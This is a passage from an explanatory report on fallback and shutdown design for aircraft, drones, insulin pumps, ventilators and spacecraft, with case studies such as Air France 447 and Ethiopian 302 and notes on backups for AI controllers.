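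According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. This seems right for fallbacks, because no test track can reproduce every place where a car might have to stop. But it means that a city or fleet buyer can't learn from approval alone where the cars will stop. They should ask to see the part of the safety case that deals with stopping places, and check that it covers a collision that the car's software has misinterpreted and a day when the whole fleet needs help.

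## Keeping an aircraft under control through a fault

A driverless car whose software has failed can usually brake where it is, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. It can circle only until its fuel runs out, so something has to fly it to a runway where it can stop safely, and the nearest one may be an hour away.

An airliner needs control even more than it needs engines. If all its engines fail at 35,000 feet, it can glide for about 20 minutes and cover more than 150 kilometres, as long as someone is steering. An airliner that nobody controls may crash within a few minutes. Designers therefore try to make control survive a fault, so that it is fail-operational, or at worst fail-degraded, in the terms of Stolte and colleagues.

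A fail-safe flight control system often has to keep working after a failure, which can mislead people who come from factory machinery, where a fail-safe robot arm stops. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a fail-safe design as one in which no single failure prevents the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Designers must also assume that further failures follow on the same flight, unless the combination is extremely improbable. JAA's *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European text, lists redundancy that keeps a function going after a failure as one way to achieve a fail-safe design.

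### Several channels and a vote

Designers begin by duplicating the channel, meaning the chain of sensors, computer and wiring that could do the job alone. The two channels can check each other, but if they disagree, neither the computers nor the pilot can tell from that alone which one is wrong, so the cautious response is to disconnect both.

With three channels, the two working ones can outvote a faulty one. Many systems use the middle of the three values, so they don't have to work out which sensor has failed. If three airspeed readings are 275, 273 and 60 knots, the middle value is 273, whereas the faulty reading pulls the average down to 203. Another arrangement uses two pairs of computers. If the two computers in a pair disagree, that pair switches itself off and the other pair takes over.

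Voting works only when the faulty channels are in the minority. If ice blocks two of the three airspeed probes, the middle value is wrong and the one good probe looks like the faulty one. Designers reduce the chance of a shared failure by making the channels different. The Airbus A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers, and the two kinds use different hardware and software. Each of the three main flight computers on the Boeing 777 contains three different makes of processor.

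Running different software on redundant computers protects against faults less than it seems to. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people independently wrote a program to the same specification. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. People tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

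When too many channels have failed, an aircraft can still lose its functions in stages. Under *normal law*, the Airbus software stops the pilot from stalling the aircraft by raising the nose so high relative to the airflow that the wings lose much of their lift. If the computers lose data they need, they change to *alternate law*, which lacks some of normal law's protections. After further failures they change to *direct law*, in which the stick commands the control surfaces with little help from the computers. The pilot keeps control throughout, but must cope with different handling just when something has gone wrong.

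### What a second channel gains, and how to lose it

Suppose that each channel fails on average once in 10,000 hours and that a flight lasts ten hours. The chance that a given channel fails during the flight is then one in 1,000. If channels fail independently, their probabilities multiply:

| Arrangement | Function is lost when | Chance per flight | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | It fails | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
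| Two that disconnect if they disagree | Either fails | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two that can each detect their own failure | Both fail | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Three with a majority vote | Any two fail | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three that can each detect their own failure | All three fail | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

A second channel makes the function a thousand times more reliable if the system can identify which channel is faulty. If it can't, the second channel doubles the chance of losing the function, although the function then disconnects cleanly instead of issuing a wrong command.

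Now suppose that 1 percent of failures come from a software fault that all channels share. With λ for the failure rate of one channel, *T* for the length of the flight and β for the shared fraction, the average rate for two self-checking channels is roughly

$$\lambda^2 T + \beta\lambda = 10^{-7} + 10^{-6} = 1.1 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

That is eleven times worse than before. A third channel would lower the figure only to about 10⁻⁶, because the shared fault accounts for nearly all of it. If every failure comes from a software fault that the same input triggers in each channel, β is 1, and two channels fail as often as one.

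An AI controller is close to this last case. Two copies of the same neural network give the same bad command in the same situation, so running them side by side protects against a broken processor but not a gap in the training. A second network trained on the same data may well share the gap. A simple, separately designed fallback, as in run-time assurance, is a better second channel because it has different weaknesses.

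### One in a billion, and what that assumes

European rules for large airliners allow a catastrophic failure an average probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion, according to the training company Sofema Aviation Services (2024). The regulations call such a failure "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to occur in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would have 0.09 expected failures of this kind over its 90 million flight hours.

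The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the target for each failure condition from a limit for the whole aircraft. All of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If about 100 different failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that risk, or one accident in a billion hours. The target therefore assumes that designers have found all the conditions and that there are about 100 of them. If there are 500, the total risk is five times higher even if every one meets its target.

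The calculation also depends on measured failure rates and on channels being as independent as the analysis assumes. Programming mistakes and wrong assumptions about what pilots will do have no measured rate. Testing can't supply one, because 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to accumulate a billion hours. The same arithmetic applies to any claim that a learned flight controller meets the target because it has flown for a long time without trouble.

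Designers must also assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely, so a very low probability of failure can't justify a single point of failure. The FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made the agency's criteria for these assessments more uniform across the systems of large aircraft, including flight controls.

### Two kinds of automatic landing

Automatic landing in fog illustrates when a system may simply disconnect after a fault. A **fail-passive** landing system, typically two autopilots that monitor each other, disconnects if they disagree and leaves the aircraft in trim and on its path. The pilot must then land by hand or climb away. A **fail-operational** system has enough channels to finish the landing automatically after one fails.

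A fail-passive system is sufficient if the pilot will be able to see the runway and land. The crew therefore uses a *decision height*, often 50 feet, at which they must have enough of the runway in view or climb away. An aircraft on a normal approach at 140 knots descends about 12 feet a second, so a pilot who takes over at 50 feet has roughly four seconds before touchdown, or slightly more because the aircraft levels off.

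If the fog is too thick for that, the landing needs a fail-operational system, and the crew uses an *alert height*, commonly 100 or 200 feet, instead of a decision height. If something fails above the alert height, the crew climbs away, but if it fails below, the remaining channels complete the landing. In visibility of 75 metres, handing control to the pilot would be useless, because an aircraft touching down at 70 metres a second travels that far in about one second.

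The same test applies to an AI controller of any machine. The controller may simply disconnect only if its substitute has enough information to take over and can act within the process safety time.

### Air France 447: the autopilot disconnects

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. According to the French investigation agency BEA's *Final Report on the Accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls went from normal to alternate law. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the system had rejected bad data and reacted as designed.

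The aircraft was still flying normally. The copilot who took over made large sideways corrections and pulled the nose up from about 2.5 degrees to 11 within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but he kept pulling back. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, when the aircraft was already falling at 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

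The stall warning became misleading. It stopped after 54 seconds because the recorded speeds had become invalid, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the copilot correctly but briefly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again.

BEA attributes the accident to a chain of events, including unsuitable control inputs and the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, but the real takeover came at night, in turbulence and without warning. Having trained a person to take over is therefore weak evidence that the takeover will work.

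The readings on the left display were wrong for only 29 seconds, and the three displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the disconnection. If something had held the nose angle and thrust steady for that minute, the crew would probably have had a working aircraft and time to think. Holding them wouldn't be safe after every fault, because it would also preserve a wrong nose angle. But a controller that has to disconnect should hand over a steady machine, and if it can't, a simpler system should steady the machine first.

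### Ethiopian 302: a switch with two effects

In the second accident, the crew switched off the automation that was causing the problem. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The Ethiopian investigators' *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor for the wing's angle to the airflow read 74.5 degrees, while the right one read about 15.

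Software called MCAS used the left reading. It was designed to lower the nose when this angle became too high, by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain raised it a little with the electric trim switch on his control wheel, and MCAS lowered it again. The captain countered that too. About 38 seconds after the first activation, the first officer proposed using the cut-out switches, and the captain agreed.

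When MCAS triggered a third time, the switches kept the stabiliser from moving. But they did this by cutting power to the electric motor that moves it, so the pilots' own trim switches no longer worked either. The pilots could now move the stabiliser only by hand, using wheels beside their seats, as AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* explains. The first officer tried the wheel and reported that it wasn't working. The engines were still near take-off power and the aircraft was above its maximum permitted speed, and at such speeds the air pressing on the tail makes the wheel very hard to turn.

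The stabiliser was stuck at 2.3 units, down from 4.6 before MCAS first acted. The pilots held the nose up by pulling on their control columns with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms). They kept climbing this way for two and a half minutes, then returned the switches to their normal position, apparently to get the electric trim back, and made two short trim corrections. MCAS activated a fourth time, and the recordings ended 23 seconds later. All 157 people on board died.

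BEA (2023) agrees with the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS first activated. This criticism has some merit. The pilots never reduced engine power, and a lower speed would have made the trim wheel easier to turn. After an earlier MAX crash in 2018, Boeing had also told airlines that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the forces before moving the cut-out switches. Even so, a shutdown is badly designed if it works only when a crew facing several alarms at once takes an extra step first.

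In STPA terms, the pilots gave the stop command too early, before returning the stabiliser to a manageable position. The switch also removed more authority than necessary. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that one of the two cut-out switches on the previous 737 generation disabled the automatic trim but left the pilots' electric trim working, whereas on the MAX either switch disabled both. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare the two sensors and stay inactive if they differ too much. This fail-passive design suits a function the aircraft can do without.

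Designers of an AI that has several functions should list everything that each off switch removes. If the person taking over needs any of it, the switch has to leave that part on.

### When nobody is on board

An uncrewed aircraft that loses its radio link to the pilot can still fly under the control of its autopilot, so designers program it with a *lost-link procedure*. A large drone may climb to a set altitude, circle at a chosen point while it tries to reconnect, and then fly to a planned landing site. A small one usually flies back to where it took off. Air traffic controllers need to know the plan beforehand, because they can't get it from the aircraft once the link is lost.

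The plan has to fit within the battery's remaining charge. A drone three kilometres away that flies at 10 metres a second needs five minutes to return in still air, but ten against a wind of 5 metres a second. Waiting for the link to come back uses the same charge.

In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its control link and flew about 23 miles towards Washington before operators regained control. A software fault had prevented it from following its lost-link procedure. If an AI flies the aircraft, the procedure should run on separate, simpler equipment, because operators can't order the AI to stop once the link is lost.

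A crash may then be the least bad outcome. *Flight termination* means ending the flight on purpose, for example by cutting the engine, releasing a parachute or locking the controls so that the aircraft spirals down. In September 2009, a US Air Force fighter shot down an Air Force Reaper drone over Afghanistan because operators had lost control of it and it was about to leave Afghan airspace. A termination system brings an aircraft down without the need for a fighter to shoot it.

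An example with invented figures shows when it is worth deliberately crashing a drone that is out of control. Suppose the crash would hit anyone within an area of 50 square metres. On farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, it would hit 0.0005 people on average. In a city with 5,000 per square kilometre, it would hit 0.25, or 500 times as many. If a drone out of control over the farmland has more than a 0.2 percent chance of coming down in the city, crashing it at once is the safer choice. If it is already over the city and there is open water a minute ahead, letting it fly on is safer.

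A termination system can also fire by mistake. If a type of drone escapes control once in 10,000 flights and the system fires wrongly once in 1,000, it causes ten crashes for each escape it ends. The system needs its own receiver and power supply so that the AI can't block it, and a trigger that a stray signal can't set off. No one would accept such a system on an aircraft with passengers.

### When the pilot can't fly

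When nobody on board can fly the aircraft, an autopilot that keeps flying helps only temporarily. In August 2005, the pilots of a Helios Airways 737 lost consciousness after the cabin failed to pressurise. The autopilot flew on to Athens and circled until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died.

Garmin's Autoland can finish a flight if the pilot stops responding or a passenger presses a button. It chooses an airport, announces its intentions by radio, lands and stops on the runway. Its first reported emergency use was on 20 December 2025, near Denver, on a twin-engined King Air with two pilots and no passengers. McMillin reports in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* that the aircraft had suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen. The FAA said that the pilot lost contact with air traffic control and that the system activated, according to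 ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025).

Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) reports that the operator said the pilots were conscious and capable throughout. Earlier reports had suggested that they had passed out. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The landing is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency. It is weaker evidence for flights where only passengers are awake, because two pilots were there to intervene. The evidence is also limited to one landing at a large airport.

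Autoland is still a good model for a fallback in one respect, because it brings the aircraft to a safe stopped state, whereas the Helios autopilot could only postpone the crash.

### What EASA asks of learned components

*First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, early guidance from Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has a chapter on what it calls AI safety risk mitigation. Applicants first have to judge whether their evidence about the training and behaviour of the learned component leaves too much risk. If it does, they add a layer of protection, which could be a form of run-time assurance with a traditional system as the backup.

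In November 2025 EASA followed with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, and a three-month public consultation. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

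A person remains part of the system at both levels, so an applicant could name the pilot as the backup. That may be enough for a component that only gives advice, but a component that moves the controls should have a backup that can fly the aircraft without the pilot for at least about a minute. The Air France crew's instruments took about that long to agree again, and by then the crew had lost control of the aircraft.

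## Falling back to a simpler controller in insulin pumps and ventilators

The backup for an insulin pump can often wait half an hour to act, while the backup on an aircraft may have to act within seconds. But the person who takes over from the pump may be asleep or a twelve-year-old, and is rarely a professional.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood, so they need a supply from outside day and night. An automated insulin delivery system has three parts. A sensor under the skin estimates blood glucose every few minutes, an algorithm on the pump or a phone calculates the dose, and the pump delivers the insulin under the skin through a thin tube called a cannula. The pump gives a slow trickle all day, called the background or basal dose, and larger doses for meals. Many systems still rely on the user to announce a meal,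 and *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* warns that users forget to do this or misjudge how much carbohydrate they are eating.

### Why neither on nor off is safe

Pump users normally take only rapid-acting insulin, so they have no long-acting insulin in reserve. If delivery stops, the insulin under the skin runs out within hours. The body then breaks down fat for energy, which produces acids called ketones. Too many ketones cause *ketoacidosis*, which can kill. According to *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls*, ketones may develop within 4 to 6 hours of an interruption.

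An experiment in *Brain functions and cognition on transient insulin deprivation in type 1 diabetes* had a similar result. Researchers gave volunteers aged 14 to 28 intravenous insulin to hold their glucose between 90 and 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), then stopped the insulin for about 5.4 hours. Glucose rose to about 260 mg/dL on average, and ketones also rose. Intravenous insulin disappears within minutes, so a blocked pump probably takes somewhat longer to have the same effect.

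An overdose can do harm sooner. If a dose acts evenly over five hours and each unit lowers glucose by a total of 40 mg/dL, six extra units would lower it by 48 mg/dL in the first hour. Someone who started at 110 mg/dL would fall below 70, the usual threshold for low glucose, after 50 minutes, and below 54, where confusion and loss of consciousness become a real danger, 20 minutes later.

A short gap in insulin delivery is usually a safer mistake than a large extra dose, but delivery cannot stay off overnight. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* recommends that users be able to stop automatic control safely for at least 15 minutes, for example to replace a sensor.

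### Insulin that is still acting

Suppose that a faulty algorithm gave the six units one hour ago and that somebody has just noticed and switched it off. With the same even action over five hours, the insulin still to act is

$$6 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{5}\right) = 4.8 \text{ units}$$

At 40 mg/dL per unit, the 4.8 units of insulin already in the patient's body will lower glucose by a further 192 mg/dL, whatever the pump does now. If the patient's glucose is now 180 mg/dL, it will fall below 70 mg/dL in about 2.3 hours.

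Suspending the background dose offsets only a small part of the fall in glucose. At 1 unit an hour, a two-hour suspension withholds 2 units, but that insulin would have taken five hours to act. By the end of the two hours, the suspension has prevented a fall of only 16 mg/dL, while the earlier dose has caused a fall of 96, so the patient needs sugar as well. If one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, 4.8 units require 48 grams, the amount in a little under half a litre of cola.

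Real insulin acts slowly at first, peaks and then tails off, and it is not safe to assume that it stops acting within five hours in everyone. *Suspension of basal insulin to avoid hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes* (Boronat, Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) reports that mealtime insulin from a pump lasts far longer in some patients, who can have repeated episodes of low blood sugar several hours after a dose.

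Suspension works better as an early measure. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* examined 52 occasions on which pumps suspended delivery because software predicted low glucose, and the ten participants took no extra carbohydrate. The suspensions lasted 41 minutes on average, and none led to low glucose. Glucose rose by about 23 mg/dL in the 35 suspensions that the researchers could measure. A rise of that size can offset a gentle decline, but not six extra units of insulin.

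Restarting the algorithm can repeat the original mistake. If it has no record of the six units, it may treat a glucose of 180 mg/dL as too high and add a correction, which would be another 1.75 units for a target of 110 mg/dL.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) suggests limiting the total dose over time, including any dose the body hasn't responded to yet. Before automatic control resumes, the device should also prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave by hand. Any controller whose actions take hours to work needs a similar record of recent automatic and manual actions, kept where its replacement can read it.

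### What takes over when a part fails

The main fallbacks are a preset background dose, suspended delivery and injections by hand. Which one applies depends on what has failed.

| What has gone wrong | What takes over | What the patient has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor readings | Preset background dose, or less | Test blood from a fingertip, dose for meals | The preset rate may be wrong |
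| Algorithm or its link to the pump lost | Preset background dose, sometimes with a low-glucose cut-off in the pump | The same | The cut-off needs sensor readings |
| Glucose low or falling fast | Suspended delivery | Take sugar if needed | Earlier insulin keeps acting |
| Pump dead or cannula blocked | Injections | Notice the failure and inject | Nothing happens automatically |

The Omnipod 5 pump gives no more than its preset background dose after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to an FDA summary republished by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy. It returns to full automation when it receives a valid reading. The trial protocol *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin* allows 30 minutes after the loss of either the phone or the sensor before the pump falls back to its preset dose. Omnipod 5 runs its algorithm on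 the pump itself, which should make a lost phone less of a problem, but means the algorithm stops if the pump breaks.

A preset dose isn't always the right first choice. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed-loop system over 3–4 weeks* describes two adults who each had severe low blood sugar an hour after the wireless link to the pump failed. The algorithm had already suspended their insulin because it predicted low blood sugar. In one case, the likely cause was extra insulin delivered by mistake while the user changed the infusion set (the tubing and cannula). Both people recovered.

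In that situation, a pump whose only fallback was the preset dose would start delivering insulin again shortly after the algorithm had stopped it for good reason. The trial protocol reduces this risk with a separate low-glucose feature in the pump, which suspends delivery at 70 mg/dL or below if sensor readings still arrive. If they don't, the pump could keep delivery suspended for perhaps an hour, sound an alarm and then resume the preset dose. Suspending delivery all night would avoid low glucose but let ketones build up.

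If an insulin pump fails, the patient has to inject insulin with a syringe or pen. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a British guideline, advises all pump users to keep a supply of pens. Manufacturers can typically provide a replacement pump within 24 hours, which is several times longer than the body can go without insulin. *Diabetes and technology* advises giving the replacement insulin within an hour of stopping the pump. When a patient switches from intravenous insulin back to the pump, it recommends running both for 60 minutes while staff check that glucose and ketones aren't rising.

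Restarting an insulin pump can be dangerous even after treatment has worked. *Relapse of diabetic ketoacidosis secondary to insulin pump malfunction* describes a 14-year-old girl who spent 42 hours on intravenous insulin for severe ketoacidosis. She then changed all the tubing and went back to her pump, but it malfunctioned and she relapsed. A fingertip blood ketone test revealed the problem.

### Ventilators and the minutes available

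A ventilator pushes air, usually with extra oxygen, into the lungs of someone who can't breathe well enough alone. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton, chooses the settings itself. *ACTiVE*, a review on the intensive care trials site The Bottom Line, describes a formula that selects the combination of breath size and breathing rate that takes the least effort. The software then adjusts the amount of ventilation based on the carbon dioxide the patient breathes out, and the oxygen and pressure based on a sensor reading of oxygen in the blood.

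The software also reduces support as the patient recovers. If the patient then breathes too little or their blood oxygen falls, the software restores the previous level. It can test whether a patient is ready to come off the ventilator by giving minimal help for about 30 minutes, and it ends the test automatically if the patient struggles. In both cases the software falls back to a setting that recently worked for this patient, which is a good default unless the patient has since become sicker.

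Doctors can switch off the automation and leave the ventilator running in a conventional mode that delivers breaths of a fixed size or pressure. Ventilators also commonly have *backup ventilation*, which starts giving breaths at a preset rate if the patient stops breathing. If the ventilator itself fails, somebody has to disconnect the patient and squeeze air into the lungs with a hand-held bag.

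That person has to be close, because by a rough estimate the patient's lungs hold only a few minutes' oxygen. A sick adult's lungs hold perhaps two litres of gas between breaths. If 30 percent of it is oxygen, the reserve is 0.6 litres. The body uses about 0.25 litres a minute, so the reserve would last less than two and a half minutes. The blood holds some more, but damaged lungs hold less. For a patient who can't breathe at all, the hospital therefore needs a bag at the bedside, an alarm that works when the ventilator has no power, and someone within earshot, rather than an engineer on call, who knows how to use the bag.

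Automation can also hide how ill a patient has become. If the lungs get worse and the software keeps raising the oxygen, the blood oxygen reading may stay normal and no alarm may sound. The FDA warns about this and recommends that devices show staff how much treatment they are giving, with alarms where necessary. Otherwise staff may find out only when the automation fails and they have to treat a much sicker patient than they expected.

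### What the ACTiVE trial adds

An earlier meta-analysis found shorter ventilation with closed-loop systems, but most of its studies were small or took place in units with varying practices, according to NEJM Clinician. The much larger ACTiVE trial was published in JAMA in March 2026 as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*.

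The researchers randomly assigned 1,514 adults at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland to INTELLiVENT-ASV or to conventional ventilation under a written protocol. All had been on a ventilator for less than an hour, and doctors expected them to need one for at least a day. The analysis covered the 1,201 patients for whom the researchers had written consent.

| Outcome | Automated | Conventional |
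|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off the ventilator, of the first 28 (median) | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The main result, days off the ventilator, showed no benefit (odds ratio 0.91, 95 percent confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06). The differences in oxygen and rescue treatment favoured the automation but were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

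The Bottom Line slightly overstates the evidence when it concludes that the trial establishes the safety of automated modes, because the confidence interval for deaths runs from 14 percent fewer to 25 percent more. The trial also excluded people with severe obesity, certain nerve and muscle diseases, or unreliable blood oxygen readings. The last exclusion matters most for a shutdown, because a bad oxygen reading is a likely cause of automation failure.

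Trained staff following a protocol did about as well as the software, so a hospital with such staff probably loses little by switching it off. This may not be true of a hospital that has reduced its staff because the software does the work.

Falling back to conventional ventilation may give staff considerably more work. *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* reports a trial of 24 patients with severe lung injury, in which staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments per patient over 48 hours with the automated mode and 17 without it. At those rates, a unit with 20 such patients would go from 20 adjustments a day to 170 if a software fault disabled the automation at every bed.

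### What the standards and rules require

The international standard for these devices is IEC 60601-1-10, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), which combines the 2007 first edition with two amendments. FDA's guidance adopts the standard's definition of a *fallback mode* as the mode or state the device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. Like the definitions of Stolte and colleagues, this definition does not cover an algorithm that works as built but gives the wrong dose. Users therefore also need to be able to switch to the fallback themselves, as they can with manual mode on Omnipod 5.

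FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends that a device in fallback mode not interfere with a user who takes over. Manufacturers should allow for the user's reaction time, access to the controls and training. The device should report why it has changed mode, how much drug it has given and how to fix the problem. Manufacturers should also verify that users can do the tasks the fallback leaves to them. The guidance isn't meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and FDA asks companies to discuss machine-learning algorithms with the agency.

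Two binding U.S. rules, both issued by FDA in 2022, apply to insulin systems. *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* covers pumps that accept commands from a separate algorithm, and *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* covers the algorithms. Both require manufacturers to keep treatment safe when the connection fails and when it returns. For example, FDA says a pump could revert to a preprogrammed safe rate. Pumps and algorithms must also stay safe when they receive data outside the specified limits, and must record commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections.

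As in run-time assurance, a company can change the algorithm without giving up the fallback, because the pump has to be safe on its own. However, neither rule sets a time limit for falling back, so a buyer needs to ask the manufacturer for one.

Little of this changed in 2025 and 2026. A revision of IEC 60601-1-10 began on 12 January 2026, according to *Medical electrical equipment*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO's page of the same title lists the revision as an approved project with a first working draft, so the existing text will apply for some time. FDA's new quality rules for manufacturers, based on the international standard ISO 13485, took effect on 2 February 2026. FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices predates these rules, and FDA tells manufacturers in the cover note to check them.

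FDA has cleared more products under the existing rule for algorithms. FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm on 3 December. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026), dated 3 February, clears Medtronic software that suspends insulin when it predicts low blood glucose. The software has no user interface of its own, so its warnings reach the user only through the pump or a phone app.

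### Judging a fallback

A preset dose needs no sensor, phone or algorithm, so it meets the usual requirement that a fallback be simpler than the controller it replaces. *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus*, an Austrian position paper, says that falling back to the preset dose keeps the risk of ketoacidosis low, but it recommends close glucose checks because the pump no longer corrects the dose automatically.

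Somebody also has to configure the fallback in advance and keep it up to date. According to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, all existing closed-loop systems revert to the user's preset rate after a failure, and a badly set rate can leave patients with persistently high or low glucose. Suppose a patient's preset rate is 1.2 units an hour, but she has lost weight and now needs only 0.8. While the algorithm works, it corrects for the difference, and she may never notice. One night the sensor fails when her glucose is 130 mg/dL. Over eight hours the pump gives 3.2 units too many. By morning about 2.2 of those units have acted, and her glucose is about 42 mg/dL.

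The algorithm can keep the preset rate current by proposing updates based on recent doses for the patient or a doctor to approve, within limits that the algorithm can't change. This is better than letting the algorithm update the rate itself, because a faulty algorithm would then corrupt its own fallback.

The device must also alert someone who can act when it changes mode. An alarm may not wake a tired teenager, and a parent's phone may be out of range. Even a user who hears the alarm may have forgotten how to manage without automation, as happens to pilots. The FDA lists this loss of skill among the hazards that manufacturers should consider. Practice helps, and so does an alarm that includes the next step, such as "test your blood now".

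Finally, the patient has to be able to tolerate the fallback until help arrives. An insulin user with a pen at home can deal with a broken pump in minutes, but the same user camping without a pen may need a hospital by evening. A ventilator that is safe in an intensive care unit may not be safe in a bedroom when the only other person in the house is asleep. A manufacturer that approves a device for home use therefore has to assess the fallback again, even if the device hasn't changed.

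## Letting a spacecraft put itself into safe mode

An alarm from a probe orbiting Saturn takes more than an hour to reach Earth, so people cannot respond to it as quickly as hospital staff can to a ventilator alarm. Engineers therefore program spacecraft to enter a fallback state called *safe mode* on their own, and to stay in it until people on the ground have worked out what went wrong.

### Why the ground can't stop a distant craft

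Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, according to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). A radio signal travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so it takes about 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. Anyone on Earth therefore learns of an event about 12.5 minutes after it happens, and a command sent in response takes another 12.5 minutes to arrive.

| Where the craft is | One-way signal time | Soonest a command can arrive after a fault |
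|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million km from Earth, towards the Sun | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Mars, average distance | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Mars, at its farthest | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Saturn, average distance | 80 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Pluto, in July 2015 | 4.5 hours | 9 hours |

The last column does not include time for noticing the fault or deciding what to do. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives an example from Cassini, which orbited Saturn until 2017. If a valve failed to close after a pressure increase, the tanks could reach a catastrophic pressure before the first warning reading arrived on Earth.

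The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California runs many of NASA's planetary missions. Its *Fault Protection* (1995) limits automatic onboard responses to failures that the ground can't practically respond to or that need action within two weeks of detection. People on the ground handle all other failures, diagnose every fault, and decide when the spacecraft returns to normal work.

A spacecraft can be out of reach even when it is close to Earth. The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi orbited at 575 kilometres, where the signal delay is negligible, but its main ground station could communicate with it only five times a day, according to the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) from Japan's space agency, JAXA. Those contacts typically lasted a little over ten minutes, and between them the satellite had to operate on its own.

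### Entering safe mode, step by step

The details differ between missions, but a typical entry goes like this:

1. A monitoring program compares a measurement, such as the voltage of the power supply, with a preset limit. It usually waits for several bad readings in a row, so that a momentary glitch doesn't count as a fault.
2. The software cancels the *sequence*, the list of timed commands that staff sent up in advance.
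3. It switches off the scientific instruments and everything else the craft can do without.
4. It turns the craft so that the solar panels face the Sun and no part gets too hot or too cold.
5. It points an antenna towards Earth, or switches to one with a beam so broad that it hardly needs pointing, and lowers the data rate.
6. The craft sends out its status and waits for commands.

Cassini ran on radioactive generators and had no solar panels, but in safe mode it still turned its main antenna towards the Sun. Seen from Saturn, the Earth is never more than about six degrees from the Sun, so this also pointed the antenna roughly at the Earth.

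If these goals conflict, JPL puts hardware safety first, then receiving commands, then transmitting. It makes sense to put receiving before transmitting because staff can try to recover a craft that has stopped transmitting, but only if it still receives commands.

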